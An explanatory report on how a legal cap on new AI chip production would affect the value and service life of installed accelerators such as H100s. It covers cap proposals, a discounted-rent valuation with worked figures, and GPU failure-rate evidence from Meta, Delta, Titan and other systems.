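# What installed AI chips would be worth, and how long they would last, if production of new ones were capped

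## What a production cap is and why it would change the value of existing chips

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic behind AI models, chiefly the multiplication of very large tables of numbers. Companies use them to train models and then to run the finished models for customers. An accelerator loses value quickly, in large part because cheaper and better ones keep arriving. A production cap is a legal limit on how many new accelerators, or how much new computing power, manufacturers may make in a given period, and it would slow or stop those arrivals. No such cap is in force anywhere, and there seems to be no published estimate of how one would affect the value of an installed fleet, meaning all the accelerators an owner already has running in data centres. Any estimate therefore has to be a projection from prices and failure rates in a market without a cap.

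Suppose a treaty limits new production, and an owner of 10,000 H100s, an AI chip from Nvidia, wants to know what they are now worth and how many years they will keep earning money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which is roughly $31,000 each, or $310 million for all 10,000. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a figure of $40,000 each, or $400 million in total. Both prices come from a market where production is not capped, so they are only a starting point. The chips would draw about 10 megawatts, using the conversion in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That paper puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about the same size, so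 the owner could not count on the chips going undetected.

### The chips, their owners and their three lifetimes

Nvidia's accelerators are usually called GPUs (graphics processing units, after their origin in video games). Nvidia announced the A100 in May 2020, the H100 in March 2022 and the Blackwell generation in March 2024. H100 systems began to reach customers in late 2022, and Blackwell systems did not arrive in quantity until around the start of 2025. By December 2026 the oldest A100s had been in use for more than six years and the oldest H100s for about four.

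A few very large companies own most of these machines. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traces 15.7 million of them to particular companies. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. The biggest buyers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs to customers including AI developers and, at times, hyperscalers. Rent is the price of using one GPU for one hour. It also matters to an owner that uses its own chips, because the owner saves that amount by not renting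 from someone else.

An accelerator has three lifetimes, which people often run together:

- Its physical life is how long it keeps working, with repair.
- Its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run, counting the value of the power and space it occupies.
- Its book life is the number of years over which the owner's accounts spread its cost.

An H100 that still works perfectly has reached the end of its economic life if a Blackwell chip in the same rack would earn enough more from the same electricity to justify the swap. Book life is an accounting judgement. A company that spreads $31,000 evenly over five years records a cost of $6,200 a year, and one that chooses six years records about $5,200, regardless of what the chip earns.

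A cap mainly extends a chip's economic life. It doesn't change how fast chips wear out, although owners who can't buy replacements have more reason to repair the chips they have. Accountants would lengthen the book life only once they had evidence that the chips would stay in use longer. Scarcity can keep an old chip profitable only while it still runs, so physical life limits how much economic life a cap can add.

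### How new chips take value from old ones

A chip can lose value through deterioration, as it wears out or fails, or through obsolescence, when it works exactly as before but something better is on sale. A production cap would affect the loss from obsolescence.

An Astral Codex Ten essay puts the fall in the price of a given amount of chip computing power at 30% a year, though it gives the figure in passing and doesn't derive it. At that rate, computing power that costs $310 million today would cost about $106 million after three years and $52 million after five. A buyer who can get new chips for $52 million will not pay more than that for old ones that do the same work, and will probably pay a good deal less, since the new ones use less electricity and have their whole physical life ahead of them. The price of new chips therefore limits the price of old ones. Under a cap, old chips could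 sell for more, because buyers might be unable to get new ones at anything near the cost of making them.

The value of existing chips depends on the quantity of new chips as well as their price. Total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that average continued, today's chips would make up 30% of world capacity in a year, 9% in two years and under 3% in three, even if none of them failed. If production stopped, they would still make up all of it. Rents would also depend on demand, which might keep growing. But the same treaty might restrict what anyone may do with existing chips and so reduce what customers will pay for them.

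A cap also has no effect unless it is below what the industry could otherwise have built and powered. Two years ago, even a fairly strict cap might have had little effect. CNAS found that electricity for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and that the tightest constraint was shifting to chip manufacturing in 2026, so a cap imposed now would probably have an effect sooner. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile computing hardware beforehand. If buyers expected a production cap, it could likewise begin with a glut, which could reduce the value of existing chips for a while.

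### Who has proposed a cap

Production is an attractive place to intervene because few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Yet only two of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compared include a production cap.

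One of those two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), gives the fullest account of how quotas might work. Production quotas are one part of its proposed "pause button" for large training runs. Authorities would first define a high-performance AI chip by its computing density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark. The United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other producers would then allot quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement. A manufacturer would need a licence to produce above set thresholds and would have to log every batch of wafers. Inspectors would compare these logs with factory output and shipping data. Penalties would range from fines to losing the licence and access to essential inputs.

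Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on two models for these quotas, which would affect the owner of a chip fleet very differently. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances from projections of legitimate use. A similar chip quota would aim to meet approved demand, and might create little scarcity for approved users. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, coordinates output for economic and strategic reasons, and its members have often restricted supply to support the price. Governments could also revise the chip quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed, and each revision could change the value of H100s bought at a scarcity price.

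The other proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten list as including production caps comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and moves every cluster bigger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Production would continue, and inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues propose a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback, in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. They give the lost value of harmless uses as the ban's drawback. For an owner of existing chips, the default terms could be worse than no treaty, since new chips would keep arriving while the rules restricted how customers could use them.

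MIRI's commentary on the draft supports treating chip sales more leniently than sales of chipmaking equipment, partly because the lifecycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years", while a factory can make chips for many. It does not specify whether this lifecycle is how long chips physically last or how long owners choose to keep them. If chips physically fail after a few years, a cap would raise rents only until then, when the fleet would be gone. If owners have replaced working chips after a few years because better ones were available, the figure depends on uncapped production and would not apply under a cap. Failure data can test whether chips physically fail that soon. The answer also matters to the treaty's designers, because a chip that runs for ten years would be a long-lasting addition to a country's capacity.

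*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), another paper from the same institute, goes further and outlines a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in the production of new AI computing hardware. Its technical options also include inspections of chip factories, which could check that a factory makes no more than a maximum number of chips. When the paper was written, AI computing power was forecast to grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Barnett and colleagues think controls on existing chips would help the moratorium but may not be necessary. A moratorium without such controls is the most favourable case for the owner of 10,000 H100s, because supply stops and the owner may still rent the chips to anyone for any lawful purpose. A moratorium may also be easier to police than a limit on the number of chips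 made. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to verifying that a factory has shut down, but expect that inspections of working factories would take significant effort to put into practice.

Several better-known plans would slow AI without capping production of AI chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, chip factories and their customers would register with governments and submit to inspection, and AI companies would work under a common ceiling on computing power. The summary mentions tradable production limits only for consumer chips, and only if their output were on course to double. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers four options for domestic regulation, all of which govern what companies do with their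 chips and models. They include a temporary pause on improving models and a minimum share of computing power for serving outside customers.

The slowdown calls of September and October 2026 do not appear to include a limit on chip production either, though proposals from November and December could differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). That would restrict who may buy without limiting total output. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to win a mutual one. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's call, and *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in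 a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that its proposer conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be out of reach.

### Three designs for a cap

The proposals leave much unspecified about what the law would count, and this matters a lot for the value of old chips. Three designs cover the main possibilities.

| Design | What the law fixes | What can still improve | Nearest proposal |
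|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | No new accelerators at all | Software, and the upkeep of old chips | The moratorium of Barnett and colleagues; MIRI's fallback |
| Chip-count limit | Number of new accelerators a year | The work each new chip can do | The quotas of Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Computing-power limit | Total new computing power a year | Manufacturing cost, and electricity per unit of work | None of those above in this form |

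Under a total ban, no generation newer than those already in production would follow. An H100 would still compete with Blackwell chips, but only with those already built, and each failure would reduce the remaining supply of accelerators. Much would depend on what the ban exempted. If it covered replacement memory and circuit boards as well as whole accelerators, it would shorten the physical lives of existing chips as well as making the surviving ones scarcer.

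A limit on the number of chips gives manufacturers a strong incentive to use their allowance on the most powerful chips they can make. Suppose the limit is one million chips a year and each new chip does the work of two H100s. The industry then adds the equivalent of two million H100s a year, and four million once a later design doubles the speed again. Existing chips would still become obsolete under this kind of cap, but more slowly. The law would also have to define what counts as one chip, which is hard because Nvidia's main Blackwell GPU already joins two large pieces of silicon in a single package, and a rule that counted packages would encourage manufacturers to join four.

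Under a limit of one million H100-equivalents of computing power a year, manufacturers could sell only half as many chips if each became twice as fast, so yearly additions would stay level even as chips improved. New chips could still do the same work with less electricity than an H100, which would leave old chips in places with expensive power exposed to competition, but an existing fleet's share of total capacity would shrink slowly and predictably. The difficulty is choosing the unit of measurement. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that memory speed, not arithmetic, sometimes limits a system. If the limit counted only arithmetic operations per second, manufacturers would be free to add faster memory, and the H100 would keep falling behind on work that depends on memory.

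## Valuing one GPU from the rent it will earn

Each of these designs would change how fast the rent on existing chips falls, and therefore what those chips are worth. Whoever buys an H100 today gets only what it earns from now on. To value it, an owner can estimate those earnings year by year, allow for the chance that the chip breaks, and discount them to today's money. Statisticians value other machines in the same way. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for compiling national accounts, treats the link between an asset's price and its discounted future income as central.

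### The formula

V = the sum, over future years t, of H × (p(t) − c) × S(t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

- V is the value today of one installed GPU, together with its share of the server and network that it needs to earn anything.
- H is the number of hours a year for which the GPU earns rent, or saves its owner from paying it.
- p(t) is the rent per hour in year t.
- c is the cash running cost per hour.
- S(t) is the chance that the chip still works in year t.
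- r is the discount rate, the yearly return the owner could get elsewhere at similar risk. At 10%, $1,000 due in a year is worth $909 now.

The sum stops when the chip fails permanently or the rent no longer covers the running cost. It does not include the price the owner paid for the chip.

A year has 8,760 hours, but few GPUs earn money in all of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the cost of running AI models, gives 70% as an example of real use, or 6,132 hours a year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses the same hours and a cash cost of about $0.40 an hour, made up of about $0.05 for power and $0.36 for colocation (space, cooling and a power connection in someone else's data centre). That cost is for an A100, but Zeoli also applies it to the H100.

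Two other sources imply a slightly lower operating cost, about $0.32 per GPU-hour. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, gives inputs for an H100 that work out to this figure. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, put the operating cost of a newer rack of 72 GPUs at around $0.2 million a year, which works out to about the same.

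### Deterioration, obsolescence and the price of new chips

Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff, two economists who measured depreciation from the prices of used assets, treat an asset's price as the discounted sum of its future rents. Anything that lowers the price must therefore lower the rents or end them sooner. Wykoff's *Obsolescence vs. Deterioration with Embodied Technological Change* (2004) splits the yearly loss in value into a rate for deterioration and a rate for obsolescence, which add up to roughly the total. If a chip loses 1% of its value a year to wear and 30% to obsolescence, it loses 30.7% in total, and a cap that ended the obsolescence would reduce the loss to 1%.

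AI models show how much obsolescence alone can reduce an asset's value, since a trained model cannot wear out. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked models sold through a large online marketplace and found that a leading model's share of revenue fell by 96% in its first year, mostly because rivals released newer ones. Chips lose value much more slowly, and the paper warns against assuming that chips and models have the same useful life.

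New chips limit the rent of old chips, just as they limit the price. Suppose a new GPU does three times the work of an old one and rents for $4.50 an hour. No customer who can get the new one will pay more than $1.50 an hour for the old one, because $1.50 buys the same amount of work on the new one. In Wykoff's model, the ratio of the two rents equals the ratio of the work the machines do. In practice, the old chip may earn less than $1.50, since three old chips use more space and electricity than one new one.

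The limit also applies to companies that use their own chips. *Getting Depreciation (Almost) Right* (Hulten 2008) describes the mechanism, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow. Better machines make the final product cheaper to produce, so its price falls and the old machines earn less from each unit they make.

Newer chips can sharply limit what an older one is worth. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 a dollar spent on the GB300, a Blackwell chip, bought 2.33 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at $26,000. On performance alone, a buyer who could readily buy GB300s would have paid about $11,200 for that H100. The comparison uses peak speeds from specification sheets, so the advantage on a real job can be larger or smaller. It also assumes that the buyer can get a GB300, which a production cap would make harder.

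The rent on new chips has a limit of its own in an open market. If it is well above the cost of owning a chip, more companies will buy chips and rent them out until it comes down. Economists call this cost of ownership the user cost, and usually associate it with Dale Jorgenson. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, write it as:

yearly rent = P × (r + δ − π)

P is the price of a new machine, r is the return on the money tied up in it, δ is the rate at which the machine itself loses value, and π is the yearly change in the price of equivalent new machines. When new machines get cheaper, π is negative and the required rent goes up. Take a chip that costs $40,000 installed, with r at 10%, δ at 1% and new-chip prices falling 30% a year. The owner has to earn about 41% of the price each year, or $16,400. Over 6,132 hours that is $2.67 an hour, and running costs bring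 it to $3.07. If new-chip prices stopped falling, the same calculation would give only $1.12. (The formula is approximate when prices move this fast, as Geske and colleagues point out.)

A production cap would affect rents differently from a halt in technical progress. If chips stopped improving but factories could still fill every order, competition would push rents down towards the $1.12 cost of ownership. Under a binding cap, nobody can add the chips that would bring rents down, so rents can stay well above that cost for as long as demand holds up.

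### How much of the loss a cap could prevent

Resale prices of ordinary computers are good evidence that wear accounts for very little of the loss. Geske and colleagues compared the new and used prices of Compaq and Gateway PCs resold between 1990 and 2001, using 3,112 observations. The average machine had lost 77% of its original price. About half of that loss came from the falling price of equivalent new machines. Apart from a discount of about a fifth that applied to any used machine, most of the rest came from newer software and networks outgrowing the old hardware. Ageing itself had a negligible effect. But when they left obsolescence out of the calculation, ageing seemed to reduce a machine's value by 15% to 25% a year. Anyone who left it out when valuing GPUs would attribute to wear a loss that a cap could prevent.

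Whelan (2000), in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, reached a similar result for older equipment by fitting a model of obsolescence to depreciation estimates based on used-equipment prices. The model fit mainframes and terminals best with no physical decay.

A cap would most directly affect the first part of the PC loss, the falling price of replacements, but it would probably also slow the second part, obsolescence. Geske and colleagues expected obsolescence to slow if hardware progress did, because cheap new hardware leads programmers to write more demanding software, but their data contain no such slowdown to test this. Software can make GPUs obsolete too. Zeoli notes that in August 2025 Nvidia dropped support for its Volta generation, launched eight years earlier, from CUDA, the software programmers use to run its GPUs. With fewer new chips to sell, Nvidia would have less reason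 to drop old ones, though a production cap would still allow it to.

An owner could also gain before rents rise, because the price of an H100 could jump as soon as buyers expected a cap and raised their estimates of future rents. Hulten separates the yearly change in a machine's price into an effect of its age and a revaluation, which is the change from one year to the next in the price of a machine of a given age. A cap would raise prices mainly through revaluation.

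### When an old chip stops paying

Whelan's model has a plain rule for retirement: a firm scraps a working computer once the machine earns less than it costs to support. If the rent falls at a constant rate, this gives a date. Write p₀ for the rent today and g for the rate of decline, so that the rent after t years is p₀ × e^(−gt). The chip reaches the end of its economic life when that equals the running cost c, which happens after

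T = ln(p₀ ÷ c) ÷ g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The rate g has to be a continuous one. A fall of 30% a year corresponds to g = −ln(0.70) = 0.357, and a fall of 18% to g = 0.198. Putting 0.30 straight into the formula gives a life of 5.9 years in the example below, when the right answer is 5.0.

Economic life depends much more on how fast rents fall than on where they start. Halving g doubles the life, while doubling today's rent adds only 1.9 years if rents fall 30% a year and 3.5 years if they fall 18%.

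### The H100 example

The example starts from a rent of $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year H100 contract in March 2026 according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. It uses a running cost of $0.40, 6,132 hours a year and a discount rate of 10%, compounded continuously. It leaves out chip failures, so S(t) is 1 until the chip retires. When rent comes in evenly and falls steadily, the yearly sum becomes:

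V = H × [ p₀ × (1 − e^(−(g + r)T)) ÷ (g + r) − c × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r ]

The first term in the brackets is the discounted rent and the second is the discounted running cost.

This section considers three widely different paths for the rent. In the first, rents fall 30% a year, roughly in line with the cost of computing on new chips. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, so the cost of a given amount of work fell by about a third a year. The plausible range for that fall is 26% to 40%. A constant rate is a simplification, because there was little progress until mid-2024 and then a rapid gain once Blackwell chips arrived. In the second path, rents fall 18% a year, which is Zeoli's figure for the A100 since 2020. In the third, rents stay flat and the chip runs for ten years, its assumed physical limit.

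If rents fall 30% a year, an H100 stops being profitable to run after 5.0 years and is worth about $18,700 today. If they fall 18% a year, it stays profitable for 8.9 years and is worth about $30,400. If rents stay flat, it earns almost $12,000 a year for ten years and is worth about $75,600. In these three cases, 10,000 H100s would be worth $187 million, $304 million and $756 million.

In this example, the assumed path of rents can change the value of the same chip by a factor of four. None of the paths is a forecast of what a cap would do. The first two come from markets without one. Under a cap, rents might rise, or they might fall if the law also restricted use.

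The other inputs matter too, though in different places:

| Change to the example | Rents fall 30% a year | Rents fall 18% a year | Flat rents, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18,700 | $30,400 | $75,600 |
| Discount rate of 5% | $19,900 | $34,000 | $94,100 |
| Discount rate of 15% | $17,600 | $27,400 | $61,900 |
| Running cost of $0.30 | $21,200 | $34,200 | $79,500 |
| Running cost of $0.60 | $14,400 | $23,800 | $67,800 |
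| Starting rent of $1.70 | $11,100 | $18,300 | $50,400 |

The discount rate has a large effect on a GPU's value when rents stay flat, but little effect when they fall quickly, because most of the money then arrives in the first two years. The choice of rate is therefore important for an owner who expects a cap to hold rents up, particularly because the later earnings depend on a law that governments could repeal.

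A higher running cost, by contrast, lowers a chip's value, and does so by the largest share when rent is already falling towards that cost. The $0.60 row may be more realistic than it looks, because colocation charges usually apply round the clock, whether or not the GPU has a customer. If Zeoli's $0.36 is such a charge, then at 70% use it comes to $0.51 per rented hour, which brings the total running cost to about $0.56.

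The starting rent matters most in the first two columns. SemiAnalysis reports that the same one-year contract cost $1.70 in October 2025, five months before it reached $2.35. Starting from the lower rent reduces the value by about 40% on either path. The timing of payments also matters. If the rent resets only once a year and the owner collects it at the end of each year, the first figure rises from $18,700 to about $23,000.

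If chips fail at a steady rate, a 1% yearly chance of permanent failure lowers a chip's value as much as adding one percentage point to the discount rate. That would reduce the first figure to about $18,500 and the flat-rent figure to about $72,500.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to use the purchase price as the value. Zeoli considers an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. At the rents of the time, it earned about $65,000 over its first three years, after running costs. A buyer today would get none of that money. The GPU's remaining earnings are worth $18,700 if rents fall 30% a year, whether the owner paid $25,000 or $40,000. For the same reason, someone who bought a new H100 today at the $31,000 implied by Scher and colleagues would lose heavily on the first path and roughly break even on the second.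 *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that by March 2026 a used A100 sold for $1,900, 84% below its launch price.

A chip's value can fall much faster than its rent, so scaling the purchase price down in line with rents can overstate what the chip is worth. On the 30% path, rent after three years is 34% of its starting level, but the chip's value has fallen to about $2,000, or 11% of the original, because most of the remaining rent covers running costs and the chip has only two years left. Value falls even if rents stay flat. A chip with a ten-year limit would be worth about $47,000 after five years, down from $75,600, because half of its earning years would be gone.

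An old chip also takes up power and space that a new one could use. Matsuoka says that an operator short of power should replace an old chip when a new one would make more profit per watt, counting the new chip's purchase price but not the old one's, which is already spent. Matsuoka expects Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, to deliver about 2.2 times as much data from memory per watt as the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast chips can run AI models.

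Suppose a new chip in the same slot would clear $0.40 an hour after all its costs. The H100 then has to earn $0.80 an hour to justify its place. On the 30% path, its owner should retire it after three years instead of five, and its value falls from $18,700 to about $10,800. A cap could shrink this opportunity cost, because a slot has no better use if there is no new chip to put in it. In a data centre short of power, an H100 could therefore gain several thousand dollars in value even if its rent followed the same path as before, unless the owner could sell the power to someone else. Matsuoka's scenarios contain a milder version of this effect, in which operators keep their old fleets running for longer because a memory shortage keeps new hardware expensive.

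Finally, a longer life raises a chip's value only by what the chip earns in the extra years. Slowing the fall in rents from 30% to 18% a year extends the H100's economic life by about four years and adds $11,750 to its value. Only about $2,700 of that comes from the years after the fifth, and the rest comes from higher rents during the first five years, when the chip would have been running anyway. If rents kept falling at 30% a year, a chip that could physically last nine years would be worth no more than one that lasted five.

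If rents stay flat, however, each extra year adds $12,000 before discounting, so the GPU's value depends heavily on the assumed ten-year limit. The value is about $54,000 if H100s last only six more years and about $93,000 if they last fifteen.

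## How long the hardware can keep running

The flat-rent example assumes a ten-year limit, which nobody has yet been able to test on an H100 because the first ones reached customers in late 2022. The evidence comes from short records of H100s and A100s and longer records of older GPUs.

Published loss rates range from under 1% to 30% a year, largely because they measure different things. Many GPU errors stop a job but clear after a reboot, and only permanent failures shrink an owner's fleet.

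### Interruptions in training runs

The best-known figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The GPUs in such a run work in step, so a fault in one can force the whole job to restart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. That is about 246 interruptions, or 10 a year for every 100 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1% of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 17.2% to faulty memory, the two largest GPU causes. Counting only those two lowers the rate to 8 a year for every 100 GPUs. The often-quoted figure that 9% of H100s die each year appears to come from a similar calculation.

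However, Meta was counting stops in training, and one bad machine can cause several. In a later run on about 32,000 GPUs, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven servers. An older run shows how misleading the 9% reading can be. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, Meta had to restart the training of OPT-175B, an earlier language model, more than 105 times in about two months on 992 A100s. If every restart had meant a dead GPU, Meta would have been losing GPUs at a rate of more than 60% a year.

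Operators also get better at preventing interruptions. With eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and the later run had 2.3. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits fell from the top cause to fourth place, with 7.4% of interruptions, and memory became the top cause, with 22.9%. Together these two causes account for about 3 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. Meta's engineers credit fixes for specific faults and "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", so some of the improvement may have come from taking weak GPUs out of service, which a fleet owner would have to count as a loss.

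### How many chips owners replaced

Data on GPU replacements is much harder to find than data on errors. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) gives replacement counts for Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Staff replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4% and 0.8% a year. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors over those 895 days, roughly 3,700 for each GPU replaced.

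These are the most relevant figures available, but they rest on only six failed chips. Two replacements in 146 days are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's GPUs also run under mild conditions. Liquid cooling keeps them at around 40°C, and average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, while the valuation example assumes that a GPU earns rent 70% of the time. Delta's H100s share a module with an Nvidia CPU, and results may differ for ordinary H100 servers.

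The counts also leave out the testing period before Delta opened, when critical errors were about ten times as frequent. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, that a single GPU produced 99% of the most disruptive type of memory error, mostly during testing. Most of an installed fleet has already been through this early phase, but chips that a buyer stockpiled before a cap and never installed have not. Some of those chips would fail soon after installation, when replacements would be hard to get.

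The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. As Titan entered its third year, its managers were pleasantly surprised to find it more stable than its predecessor, which had no GPUs, The Next Platform reported in *Lessons Learned on the World's Largest GPU Supercomputer*. But in 2016 Titan's GPUs began to fail because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding, as Oak Ridge's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* explains.

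*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) describes two errors that pointed to a failing resistor and often led to a replacement: memory data too corrupted to correct, and loss of the GPU's connection to the rest of the computer. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 3,093 GPUs with the memory error and 1,127 with the connection error, out of 19,319, so about 22% failed at least once over the machine's life. The original study covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, so the average failure rate was about 4% a year. Even if all these failures had come in the last three years, the rate in those years would have been about 7.5% a year. Both rates could be too low if Oak Ridge replaced many boards before they failed.

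*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, nonetheless assumes, based on Titan's GPUs, that computing hardware depreciates by 30% a year. This is one of the highest loss rates in use, and as a rate of physical loss it is hard to derive from Titan's failure counts.

An owner of 10,000 H100s could still face a manufacturing fault like Titan's, which appeared in the fourth year after three good ones. The oldest H100s are only now about four years old, so their record does not rule this out. A fault shared across the chips could disable thousands of them within a few months, and estimates that assume a steady yearly failure rate miss this risk.

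An even more alarming number from Summit, Titan's successor, cannot be a count of dead chips. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) mentions 250,000 GPU failure logs from 2020, when Summit had 4,626 nodes with six V100s each. That is about nine log entries per GPU in one year.

| System | GPUs | Period | What counted as a failure | Yearly rate |
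|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | GPU problem that interrupted training | 10% |
| Later Meta run | About 32,000 | About 74 days | Memory or computing fault that interrupted training | 3% |
| Delta | 448 A100s | 895 days | Replacement | 0.4% |
| Delta | 608 H100s | 146 days | Replacement | 0.8% |
| Cluster of used GPUs | 128 V100s | One year | Permanent GPU failure | 0.8% |
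| Titan | 18,688 K20Xs | About six years | First serious error | 4% |
| Summit | 27,756 V100s | One year | Log entry | About 900% |

The used V100s belong to DumpsterCluster, which Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built entirely from second-hand parts. They recorded 58 incidents in a year, 50 of which needed only a reset. The other eight were hardware failures: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. One failure among 128 GPUs is a rate of 0.8%, though the team had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones. The paper's "device failure rate" of 6.25% is all eight hardware failures divided by the number of GPUs.

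### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

A much shorter estimate has circulated since 2024, when an unnamed Google architect reportedly said that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* traces the quotation to a post on X by an account called Tech Fund, and says that the range applies to heavily used GPUs and that lightly used ones last five years at most. According to Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, the architect advised that owners could extend a GPU's life by using it less. The estimate was reported without the number of chips, the period of observation or a definition of failure.

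Delta lost four of its 448 A100s in 895 days. As a rough comparison, it would have lost about 250 if GPUs failed at a constant rate and lasted three years on average. Halving that failure rate, because Delta's GPUs were only about half utilised, still gives 150.

Chip sellers and cloud companies have responded with examples of chips that lasted a long time. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. CoreWeave has since signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after their launch. Both companies have a financial interest in long chip lives. The surviving chips could also be fully used even if many others had failed, and CoreWeave may have installed its A100s well after the 2020 launch.

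The big cloud providers have a similar record. Microsoft's Azure withdrew its K80 and P100 machines in 2023, about nine and seven years after Nvidia launched those GPUs, and its V100 machines in 2025, about eight years after launch. Amin Vahdat, a Google executive in charge of AI infrastructure, said in November 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, were fully utilised. Azure retired its machines when newer ones were freely available, so its retirement dates probably understate how long the chips could have run.

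Better evidence comes from Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer whose operator doesn't sell chips. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that its GPUs do intensive work 85–94% of the time for five to six years, then move to lighter duties for several more. The paper assumes that the 1,456 H100s installed in 2024 will last ten years, with six years of intensive use and four of lighter use. That assumption extrapolates from older chips, but Jean Zay's heavy use makes it more like a commercial fleet than Delta is.

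A chip that still works may use too much electricity to be worth running. Cao and colleagues found that their V100s used about 2.4 times as much electricity per token (a word or piece of a word) as H100s on a language model with 8 billion parameters, and about 30 times as much on one with 70 billion. The larger model has to be spread across many V100s, because each one in their cluster has only 16 gigabytes of memory. A100s with 80 gigabytes used only about twice as much electricity as H100s on that model. H100s also have 80 gigabytes, and how long they stay worth running will depend partly on whether developers keep making models that fit. Under a strict cap, developers would have good reason to do so, since most customers would be using old chips.

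### Repair, spare parts and software under a cap

A cap could lower the rate at which chips leave service, even if they broke as often as before, because more of them would be worth repairing. Suppose it costs $3,000 to fix a broken H100. If rents fall 30% a year, an H100 is worth only about $2,000 after three years, so the owner throws it away. If rents stay flat, it is still worth $47,000 after five years, so the owner repairs it. If technicians could rebuild one working GPU from every two broken ones, a failure rate of 9% would reduce the fleet by only 4.5% a year.

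A technician can replace a fan, a power supply or a component on the circuit board. High-bandwidth memory is much harder to replace because manufacturers bond it into the same package as the processor. This is a problem for H100s. Both H100s that Delta's staff replaced had memory faults, whereas the four A100s they replaced had failed to start up.

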